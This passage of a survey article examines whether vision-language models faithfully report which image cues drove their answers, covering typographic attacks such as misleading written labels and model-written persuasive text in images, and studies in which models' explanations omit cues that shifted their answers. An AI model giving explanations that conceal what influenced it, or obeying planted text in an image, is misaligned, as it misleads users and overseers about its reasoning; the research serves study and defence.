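# Whether vision-language models can report which image features drove their outputs

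## How a vision-language model answers and explains, and how its account can be checked

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts, interpret medical scans and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Most VLMs can also explain their answers. For example, a model shown a photograph of a bird might answer that it is a waterbird and cite its webbed feet as the reason. This explanation implies both that the bird has webbed feet and that the model used them to identify it. Even if the feet are webbed, the model may have relied on the lake in the background instead.

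The lake in this example is a cue, a feature of the input that can push the answer towards one option. It is also a shortcut, because lakes often appear with waterbirds but are not evidence that this bird is one. Whether a VLM can report which cue moved its answer depends first on how it generates text about an image.

### From picture to words

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes most VLMs as having a visual encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention layers then mix information between the vectors, so that the vector for a bird's eye also carries some information about the head around it. The connector converts the resulting vectors into image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those the language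 model uses for pieces of words.

The connector can be very simple. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplied the encoder's features Z by a single trained matrix W to get the image tokens, H = W·Z. In Qwen3-VL, a later family of open models, a small two-layer network merges each 2×2 block of features into one token. Features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then handles image tokens much as it handles words. In the preceding Qwen2.5-VL models, image tokens enter the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

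Some image detail is lost before it reaches the language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches. The model then pools these 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens, so each token combines 16 patches. A detail that the pooling removes can affect neither the answer nor the explanation.

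Some VLMs have no separate encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 passes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one large matrix into the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the early and middle layers of that language model do the work of an encoder. When the experimenters corrupted the image tokens' internal states at different layers, they found that the output still depended strongly on those states as late as layer 22.

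The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image I, the question Q and whatever text it has already written:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | I, Q) = ∏ p(tᵢ | I, Q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

### Where the explanation comes from

Nothing in this loop changes when the model passes from answering to explaining. The model goes on choosing likely next tokens, and the order of the two parts decides what can influence what. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, distinguish explanations E that come before the answer a from explanations that come after it. The formula above splits accordingly:

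- chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer: p(E | I, Q) · p(a | I, Q, E)
- post hoc explanation, which a user requests after the answer: p(a | I, Q) · p(E | I, Q, a)

A chain of thought is one of the inputs to the answer, so it can help cause the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the image I and the question Q, so a cue in the image can affect it without appearing in the reasoning. The model writes a post hoc explanation after it has answered, by producing text that is likely to follow such an answer to such a question. It still has access to intermediate results from the earlier computation, so a correct report is possible, but no step in the design compares the report with the computation.

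There is some evidence that VLMs use their input differently when they answer and when they explain. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, examined four open VLMs of 7 billion parameters each. They estimated how much each piece of the input contributed to each output token by hiding random subsets of the input and recording how the token's probability changed. Text contributed more than the image in every task. The image's share was significantly larger for explanations than for answers, and the difference was greater for chains of thought than for post hoc explanations. An explanation rich in visual detail can therefore make the answer seem more reliant on the image than it was. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

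A user can also ask directly about influence, for example whether the answer would have been different without the picture. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) turned this kind of question into an experiment in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They gave a VLM one of two inputs, asked what it would answer if it also had the other, and then supplied the other. The model's prediction is a specific answer, which the experimenter can compare with the one it actually gives. Free-form explanations seldom contain such a definite prediction.

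Many current models, such as Gemma 4 in its thinking mode, write a reasoning trace before the reply. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on text-only multiple-choice questions with planted hints. A keyword count found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and about 28.6% of the replies. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the pattern varied with the kind of hint. When a professor's suggestion swayed the model, both texts mentioned the professor in 58.8% of cases. When the hint that swayed it presented the answer as improperly obtained, hint-related words appeared only in the reasoning trace in 62.7% of cases. A reader who sees only the reply, or a provider's summary of the reasoning, may therefore miss a report that the model wrote.

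### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A system that learns to write explanations from human examples will tend to produce plausible ones, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, could mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

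VLMs add a third property to distinguish, which is how accurately the explanation describes the picture. He et al. show a case in which a model wrongly said a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun was at its highest. The clock was there, but the explanation never gave the time on it, and the shadows did not show what the model claimed. A person who could not see the photograph would have had little reason to doubt the answer. Checking the explanation against the picture exposes this sort of error. It would not help in the waterbird case, because the webbed feet are in the picture and the only doubt is whether they influenced the answer.

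For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People do not know how the model reached its answer, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. Scoring an explanation by whether the answer was right does not help either, since a wrong answer can have a perfectly faithful explanation ("the lake made it look like a waterbird"). They also expect every explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, because any explanation simplifies, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

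### Agreement with behaviour and agreement with internal computation

A model's "reasoning process" can mean either how its behaviour depends on its input or the computation that produces its answer. Javadov and colleagues use the term behavioural faithfulness for agreement between a model's account and what the model does when the experimenter changes its input. For example, if a VLM attributes its answer to the picture alone, the answer should stay the same when the text is removed. Internal faithfulness is a much stricter standard because it requires the account to match the computation that produced the answer.

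A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process that produced the answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic followed the computations inside its model Claude as it added two numbers. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Because this account named the right numbers and the right operation, a test that changed the numbers would not have detected that it described the wrong procedure.

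Most tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, which are all that outsiders can get from many commercial models. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests should not be called faithfulness tests. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if the parts of the network that produce them hardly overlap. Examining those parts would not fully settle whether the explanation is faithful either, because nobody has established how much overlap a faithful explanation needs.

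Their objection matters in practice, because different tests give very different results on the same models and data. But a behavioural test can still refute an explanation. If the answer changes whenever the lake is removed and the model keeps citing the feet, the explanation has left out something that mattered, whatever the model computed internally. Confirming that an explanation is accurate is harder. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise against treating a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without further verification, though they would keep it for communication and monitoring.

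### The intervention test

The basic behavioural test is an intervention, a controlled change to the input or the model's internal state. The experimenter changes one feature, keeps the rest the same, and observes whether the answer changes. If it does, the feature had an effect, and the experimenter then checks whether the explanation names that feature.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, and their chains of thought gave reasons for it without mentioning the added feature. Later text-only studies used the same design. In one by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited by Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the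 hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Parcalabescu and Frank carried the test over to VLMs in 2024, and Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended it to cues in the image itself. They build each question in two versions. In one the cue favours the right option, in the other the wrong option, and everything else stays the same. The difference between the model's accuracy on the two sets is the accuracy gap. Where the answer follows the cue, another language model reads the chain of thought and sorts it into one of three classes:

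- relied, if the model gave the cue as at least part of its reason
- discarded, if the model mentioned the cue but did not treat it as relevant
- unmentioned

Only the first counts as faithful in their study. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader criterion. It records an acknowledgment if the explanation explicitly refers to the cue, even to reject it, but not if the explanation only repeats the suggested answer. An acknowledgment that also gives the cue as a reason for the answer is a stated reliance. The rates of acknowledgment and stated reliance can differ widely for the same set of explanations.

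### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher shows a VLM 100 pairs of questions, each about which of two objects is closer to the camera, and draws a small mark beside one object. The model gets 80 right when the mark favours the right option and 50 right when it favours the wrong one, an accuracy gap of 30 points. The pairs break down like this:

| | Right when the mark favours the wrong option | Wrong when the mark favours the wrong option | Total |
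|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the mark favours the right option | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Wrong when the mark favours the right option | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In 62 pairs (46 plus 16) the model stuck to the same object wherever the mark was. In 34 it chose the marked object both times, and in 4 it chose the unmarked object both times. If the mark had no effect, those 38 flips should split about evenly, 19 to a side. McNemar's test, which Balasubramanian and colleagues use for paired questions, measures how far the split departs from that. With a flips towards the mark and b flips away from it,

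χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b) = (34 − 4)² / 38 ≈ 23.7

The usual threshold for significance, p < 0.05, corresponds to a value of about 3.8. A value of 23.7 would come up by chance roughly one time in a million.

Pairs are not always available. A researcher who studies real photographs of birds on land and on water cannot easily get the same bird in both settings, and has to compare two different sets of pictures. In that case, Balasubramanian and colleagues use a z-test for the difference between two proportions. If the 80 and the 50 correct answers had come from two unrelated sets of 100 pictures, z would be about 4.4, and its square, which is on the same scale as McNemar's statistic, would be about 19.8. The same gap is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be with paired pictures, because some pictures are harder than others and pairing removes that source of noise.

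The researcher then reads the explanations for the 34 flips towards the mark. If 3 of them give the mark as a reason, stated reliance is 3/34, or about 9%. If another 5 mention the mark but dismiss it, acknowledgment is 8/34, or about 24%, and stated reliance is still 9%. A few of the 34 flips probably happened by chance, perhaps about 4, since there were 4 flips in the other direction. Removing 4 from the denominator would raise stated reliance only to 10%. The small sample matters more, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 34 runs from roughly 3% to 23%.

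### When the explanation does not mention the cue

The model may have left the mark out of the remaining explanations because it never perceived the mark in a form it could put into words, rather than to conceal it. Parcalabescu and Frank raised this objection to the text-only test in 2023, arguing that nobody should expect a model to verbalise a feature it does not recognise. The objection seems more serious for images. A written hint reaches the language model as words, whereas a thin outline reaches it as a slight change in a few image tokens, which could change a close decision without being enough for the model to identify an outline. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that they cannot distinguish a failure to perceive from a failure to report using their counts, because they did not separately test whether the model could identify the marks. Asking the model to find the mark would help,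 although success would show only that it can find one when told to look.

The model may also have registered the mark and left it out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission can mean only that the explanation is incomplete, since any explanation in words compresses a computation spread over a whole network. In their experiments on text-only tasks, larger budgets for generating text made models mention a planted hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning in the chain of thought. These findings reasonably support the view that the chain of thought helps produce the answer. They are less help to a user who needs to know about the mark, because an incomplete explanation may have the same consequences for that user as a false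 one.

Finally, the model might have given the same answer with no mark at all. If its answer changes between two marked versions of a picture, the mark's position affected at least one of the answers, but the change doesn't show which. For example, the model might have chosen the wrong object on the unmarked picture, and the mark might have corrected it in the favourable version. The mark then didn't influence the wrong answer, so the model's explanation of that answer needn't mention it. Including an unmarked version of each question identifies such cases, but if a picture contains several pieces of evidence for one answer, removing any one of them may not change the answer.

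## Written words in the image: the apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it to a Granny Smith apple and showed a photograph of it to CLIP, a model that matches images to captions (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly, but it now chose "iPod" with near certainty, according to a summary by DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah in the *Alignment Newsletter*. This is a typographic attack, in which writing placed in an image makes a model answer according to the words instead of the object shown. OpenAI pointed out that the attack needs only pen and paper.

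Typographic attacks are a good test of whether models can report the cues that drove their outputs, because the cue is already a word and most VLMs can transcribe a clearly written label.

### How the label outweighs the apple

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained both on captioned pictures from the internet so that each picture's vector would lie close to its caption's vector. Captions for photographs of shop signs or book covers often repeat the words shown. An image encoder that can read matches such pairs better, so CLIP learned to read even though nobody set reading as a task.

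Training data affects how much written words in an image influence a model. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders of the same design trained on different image collections, using photographs of objects next to misleading handwritten notes. An encoder trained on LAION-2B, a large web collection, identified 69.16% of the objects, while one trained on a collection filtered for captions that overlap with standard object names identified 91.82%.

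Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same idea in different forms, which they called multimodal neurons. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and when the researchers activated it, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. Such a neuron produces much the same signal whether the picture contains the thing or its written name.

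To classify a picture, a user gives CLIP a list of candidate captions, such as "a photo of a Granny Smith" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP compares the picture's vector v with each caption's vector t and turns the results into probabilities:

p(k | I) = exp(s · cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(v, tⱼ))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and s is a scaling factor learned in training. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one caption's probability can rise only if others fall. Scaling also turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With s = 100, the highest value CLIP's training allows, a lead of 0.02 in similarity gives odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, or about 88% against 12%. In an example from Westerhoff and colleagues, a CLIP-type model gave nearly the same split for a clock beside a note reading "taxi", assigning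 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock".

Writing can also push CLIP towards the right answer. In an experiment by Stanislav Fort that Shah describes, adding a handwritten label with the correct class to each test picture raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Whether relying on a label is a mistake therefore depends on the label, but a user would want to know about it either way.

### Whether CLIP also represents the apple

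Shah objected to the conclusion that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The picture shows an apple with a paper label, and CLIP may well represent both the apple and the label. But the list of captions doesn't include "apple with a label reading iPod", so CLIP has to pick one of the two. A reader, Gwern Branwen, replied with demonstrations that better-worded captions greatly weaken the attack.

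Later experiments largely support Shah. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it. CLIP chose the wrong caption when the only options were "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat". When the options also included captions such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", it could distinguish the animal from the writing.

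In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on CLIP's image encoder, using pictures with a wrong class name printed over them. Linear probes are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. At the last layer, the probes recovered the written word with over 99% accuracy in every CLIP model tested. Other probes recovered the object, with accuracy that rose gradually through the layers. CLIP can therefore misclassify a picture even when its encoder holds information about the object, because the writing has more weight than the object when CLIP compares the picture with a short list of captions.

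CLIP outputs only similarity scores, so it cannot report which image features drove them, and it produces no explanation to check for faithfulness. A VLM that generates text could write "an apple with a label that reads iPod" and add whether the apple or the label determined its answer.

### The attack on models that generate text

Many early generative VLMs used CLIP's image encoder, and researchers soon found that text in images could mislead them too. Cheng and colleagues printed wrong answers on pictures for four kinds of question: what an object is, what colour it is, how many objects there are, and questions that need everyday knowledge. Text that was easier to see misled the models more. The added text lowered accuracy by an average of 42.07 percentage points across the tasks. Fuller prompts, including requests to describe the picture, reduced the loss to 13.90 points. In this case,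 writing out the visual evidence before answering helped the models use it.

Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, made the words more persuasive. They put the text on white strips above and below the picture, so it never covered the object. The text was either a randomly chosen wrong class or a wrong class proposed by a VLM, along with a sentence the VLM wrote to support it. The accuracy of GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, fell from 72.7% to 66.0% with the random class and to 31.8% with the supported one. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 27.3% and 9.9%. Telling the models to ignore the text helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA a little, but it made two other models worse.

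The supporting sentences complicate any later test of explanations. One justified a wrong car brand by describing the car's old-fashioned look as a new take on an old design. A model could repeat this as its own reason. That explanation would be plausible and fit the picture, but it would leave out that the reason came from the supporting sentence.

The SCAM benchmark moved the attack from edited pictures to real photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, which gave 1,162 pictures with 660 different objects and 206 different words. In a second version of every photograph, Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The object and the note remain, so a change in the answer must come from the writing. The models chose between the object and the written word:

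| Model | Accuracy with writing covered (%) | Accuracy with writing visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23 | 88.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |

Guessing between the two options would give 50%. This CLIP model scored lower because it picked the written word about twice as often as the object. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same CLIP encoder, yet the larger one identified the object in 84.85% of the photographs. This further supports Shah's point, since the language model could hardly identify the object so often if the encoder had discarded the information about it. The comparison is not exact, because LLaVA receives the vectors for individual patches, while CLIP's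 classification uses a single summary vector.

By 2026 a plain note misled some models very rarely, but better-chosen words still misled them often. Lu, Yin and Huang (*QuISE*, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of the SCAM photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 54.8% on pictures with the kind of model-written text that Qraitem and colleagues introduced, and the open model InternVL3.5-8B got only 4.5% of those right. Some of those errors would have occurred without the writing, but GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose to 76.7% when irrelevant words replaced the misleading ones, so the misleading words probably accounted for at least 22 points. These models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest current ones may resist better.

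Lu and colleagues also tested which aspects of the writing mislead models. On 600 attacked pictures, two open VLMs averaged 57.08% accuracy. Changing how the words looked, for example by blurring or rotating them, raised this to 64.64%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% on clean pictures. Words relevant to the question had far more influence than irrelevant ones, even when the irrelevant words named something visible in the picture. A faithful explanation of such an error would therefore have to mention what the writing said, not just that it was there.

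### The attention heads that carry written words

Research on CLIP's internals has partly traced how writing in an image affects the answer. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head controls how much information is taken from each part of the image. In the CLIP models that Hufe and colleagues studied, an extra vector called the class token collects this information, and CLIP compares the token's final state with the captions.

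Hufe and colleagues added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they computed how much of the class token's attention to the picture went to the patches with writing:

T = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

Most attention heads did not attend more to the writing than to the rest of the image. In the model examined most closely, a few heads had scores for attention to the writing more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The probes' accuracy on the written word began to rise steeply only after these heads.

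To find out whether the heads caused the errors, the researchers switched them off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures had dropped by one percentage point. At most 10.1% of a model's heads stayed off. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with a wrong class name printed on them rose by 16.74 to 22.06 percentage points across five CLIP models. The written word also lost influence gradually as the researchers moved more of these heads' attention away from the picture. In one example, the probability of the correct answer, "firearm", rose from 3.2% to 75.4%, while that of the written word, "banana", fell from 96.8% to 24.6%.

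Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) have since found such heads without using class labels. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, they broke each head's output into simpler components and checked which of them depended on patches with text. Suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy over five CLIP models from 55.1% to 70.8% on one set of attacked pictures and from 45.6% to 75.8% on another, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.4 points. With a related way of choosing heads, the largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points. When they suppressed random sets of the same number of heads, the average effect over twenty draws was never above 7.9 points, and it was negative in three of the five models.

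These heads respond more to how writing looks than to what it means, because tests with scrambled letters identified nearly the same heads as tests with real words in the smaller of two CLIP models, and broadly similar ones in the larger. This is compatible with the finding that meaning drives the errors, since the heads may pass on whatever is written, and the word then determines which answer becomes more likely.

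The evidence is much weaker for models that generate text. When Liu and colleagues switched off the corresponding heads in the encoders of such VLMs, accuracy in one model line rose by only about one point, and switching off random heads worked almost as well on the easier questions. InternVL3.5 showed no change. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), had reported "substantial gains" for generative VLMs. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated a difficulty with generative VLMs, because models such as LLaVA also pass the patch vectors to the language model, and those vectors can carry the written word. Researchers can now identify components in CLIP through which a word changed the answer, but nobody has shown an equally clear route in a generative VLM, which could also give an explanation to compare with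 it.

### Reading the words and admitting their influence

The main typographic benchmarks do not give models a chance to explain their answers. The SCAM prompt tells the model to reply only with "(a)" or "(b)", Qraitem and colleagues asked for an option number, and Cheng and colleagues asked for a letter. Lu and colleagues scored only the answers. None of these studies records how often a misled model mentions the misleading word when it explains itself, and direct evidence appears scarce. Experiments on other cues do examine explanations, including some that overlay hints on images in depth questions and some that put hints in the image instead of the prompt.

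A model's ability to read text in an image does not show that it can report relying on that text. Suppose a model calls a clock with a note reading "taxi" a taxi. If it writes "there is a note that says taxi, but the shape is that of a taxi", it has acknowledged the note and denied that it mattered. If it writes "I went by the note", it has stated its reliance. If it writes only "this is a taxi because it is a vehicle for hire", it has repeated the word without referring to the note, which is a silent failure. Silent failures are easy to miscount in typographic attacks because the cue and the wrong answer are the same word. A keyword search for "taxi" would also match explanations that never mention the note, so a grader has to look for a reference to the writing itself.

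Transcription can also go wrong. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six recent commercial models on 300 images in which two texts occupied the same space, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read the shaded text correctly 96.3% of the time. The models read the outlined text well, but none got more than 1% of the shaded texts right, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find them. With that prompt, the two Gemini models usually returned two texts anyway, but in most cases the second was unrelated to the real one. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines vanished, all six models read the shaded text correctly at least 93% of the time. A model asked directly about writing in an image may therefore invent an answer, and a model that fails to report a text may still be able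 to read it under other conditions.

One step in Lu and colleagues' defence comes closest to a report of influence. Before any editing, the VLM reads the text in the picture and selects the pieces that might influence its answer. The defence then replaces those pieces with irrelevant words in two different ways, and adopts the new answer if both versions produce the same one. If the model selects nothing, the original answer stands. The method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, depending on the model. In most of the corrected cases, the model had presumably selected the misleading words, since they would otherwise have stayed in the picture.

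This suggests that VLMs can often identify misleading text as a possible influence when asked. However, the model only names text that might matter, without reporting whether that text affected its answer. It could also do well by selecting nearly everything, and Lu and colleagues do not report how accurate the selections were. They also tested a method that asks the model to inspect suspicious text or logos and then answer with the result available. This corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors, so asking the model to look for misleading text usually did not stop it from following that text.

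SCAM's paired photographs would allow a direct test. An experimenter could ask the model for an answer with reasons, keep the photographs it got right with the writing covered but wrong with the writing visible, and count how many explanations mention the writing and how many say the answer relied on it. The differences in the table imply at least 454 such photographs for the smaller LLaVA model, about 95 for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 31 for GPT-4o, if their answers stayed the same in this format. The GPT-4o sample would be small. If half of the 31 explanations mentioned the writing, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a third to two thirds.

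## Box outlines, backgrounds and gender: which visual shortcuts models admit

Balasubramanian and colleagues put misleading cues into questions and pictures and then read the models' chains of thought, a step missing from the main typographic benchmarks. They first planted small cues in questions about depth, then used two existing datasets in which the cue is part of what the picture shows. In one, the cue is the scene behind a bird, and in the other it is the gender of a person whose hair colour the model has to judge. Models often said they had relied on the scene, but almost never said they had relied on gender.

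### Six cues in depth questions

The base task consists of 100 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual perception. Each question asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and coloured boxes in the picture mark the two objects. VLMs find these questions fairly hard, which leaves room for a cue to matter, and the boxes are easy to alter. The correct object is equally often option (A) and option (B), and equally often on the left and on the right. The researchers used three cues in the text and three loosely matching ones in the image:

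| Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|
| A hint in the question, such as "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written over the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left and which on the right |

The researchers tested twelve models. Six were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason. The researchers classed two others as supervised reasoning models, which learn by imitating written chains of thought. The remaining four (QVQ-72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In some runs, the models saw only the questions. In others, they first saw 25 worked examples, and in part of these runs the cue pointed to the right answer in every example.

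GPT-4.1 sorted the chains of thought into the classes "relied", "discarded" and "unmentioned". For example, one model wrote that the hint suggested the bookcase but that the table was clearly in front, which counts as discarding the hint. Another wrote that the hint must be wrong but that it would follow the hint as instructed, which counts as relying on it.

The choice of judge affects such labels. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three classifiers to judge the same 10,276 cases in which a cue had influenced a text-only model. They rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the explanations faithful, and for one model two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 points. Small differences between models or cues therefore mean little, but a different judge is unlikely to erase a gap as large as that between admitting a cue almost never and admitting it most of the time.

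### Which planted cues the models admitted

The researchers measured stated reliance only in pairs where the answer flipped towards the cue. In the instruction-tuned and supervised models, stated reliance was effectively zero, however large the accuracy gap. The models trained by reinforcement learning had smaller gaps and much higher rates of stated reliance. The paper shows these rates only in charts, so they are better for ranking the cues than for comparing them exactly.

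Even in the reinforcement learning group, the models mentioned relying on text cues more often than image cues, and on explicit hints more often than marks. They hardly ever mentioned relying on box thickness or left-right position, although both cues shifted answers. The worked examples widened these models' accuracy gaps when the cue was always right, but did not lead the models to mention the cue more often. Rahimiakbar and colleagues have since extended this design to measure both acknowledgment of the cue and resistance to it.

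The models more often reported relying on the cue when it favoured the wrong option than when it favoured the right one, which is a more encouraging result for users who want to catch errors.

Each rate comes from a small number of explanations. An accuracy gap of 20 points over 100 pairs implies at least 20 flips towards the cue. If none of 20 explanations gives the cue as a reason, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Near-zero rates in eight models make a rate that high less likely. The questions also have only two options, so whenever the cue favours the wrong object, every error matches the cue, including errors the cue didn't cause. With four options, a researcher could see whether errors cluster on the marked object.

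### Does reinforcement learning make models more open?

The difference between the groups suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to report their cues, but one of the two "supervised" models, VLM-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The paper that introduced it, *VLM-R1* (2025), describes using a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. VLM-R1 still almost never reported relying on the planted cues, so this kind of training is not sufficient. Three of the four models with higher rates are commercial systems of undisclosed size, and other differences in how their developers built them could explain the result.

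Text-only models allow a closer comparison. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features of loan applications that changed a model's decision without appearing among the reasons it gave. They first removed the features that the model regularly cited, which made up 97.0% of the candidates for QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and 97.2% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The same number of uncited influences remained for both models.

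The reward may matter more than the general method. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy rose while agreement between the reasoning and the final answer generally fell. Closed models from OpenAI and Google, which Zhao and colleagues tested but did not train, were much more consistent, and their outputs often identified misleading captions.

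Balasubramanian and colleagues' comparison has two further limits. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to prompt the Gemini models to write theirs out in the reply. A cue that appeared only in the hidden reasoning would have counted as unmentioned, so these models may mention cues more often than the reported rates suggest. All twelve models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released several newer generations.

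### Birds on the wrong background and blond men

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, in 2020. The pictures combine bird photographs from the CUB collection with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes, according to *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes four groups, because each bird is a waterbird or a landbird and each background shows water or land. The task is to name the type of bird.

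The dataset was designed to test classifiers trained on it. As *SpurLens* (2025) explains, most waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water, while the test pictures balance the combinations of bird and background, so a classifier that has learned to use the background does badly. VLMs are normally tested without this training, so if the background affects their answers, they probably learned the link between water and waterbirds from their ordinary training data. *SpurLens* found significant background effects in every VLM it examined, but warned that some errors may come from the unnatural look of the pasted birds. VLMs also follow shortcuts in natural pictures. The best model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored only 37.9% on a benchmark of errors linked to naturally occurring shortcuts.

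CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. Blond hair is more common among the women than among the men, so a model could use gender to guess whether someone is blond. No one had to construct this shortcut, because it comes from the photographs themselves. Balasubramanian and colleagues put blond men and non-blond women in the set where gender misleads, and everyone else in the set where it helps. For Waterbirds, they separated birds on matching backgrounds from birds on mismatched ones. The table gives their results in per cent:

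| Model | Waterbirds accuracy, cue helps | Waterbirds accuracy, cue misleads | Stated reliance on background | CelebA accuracy, cue helps | CelebA accuracy, cue misleads | Stated reliance on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72 | 54 | 81 | 91 | 89 | 0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 98 | 85 | 72 | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93 | 34 | 67 | 91 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 64 | 76 | 91 | 88 | 0 |
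| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98 | 75 | 88 | 92 | 82 | 0 |
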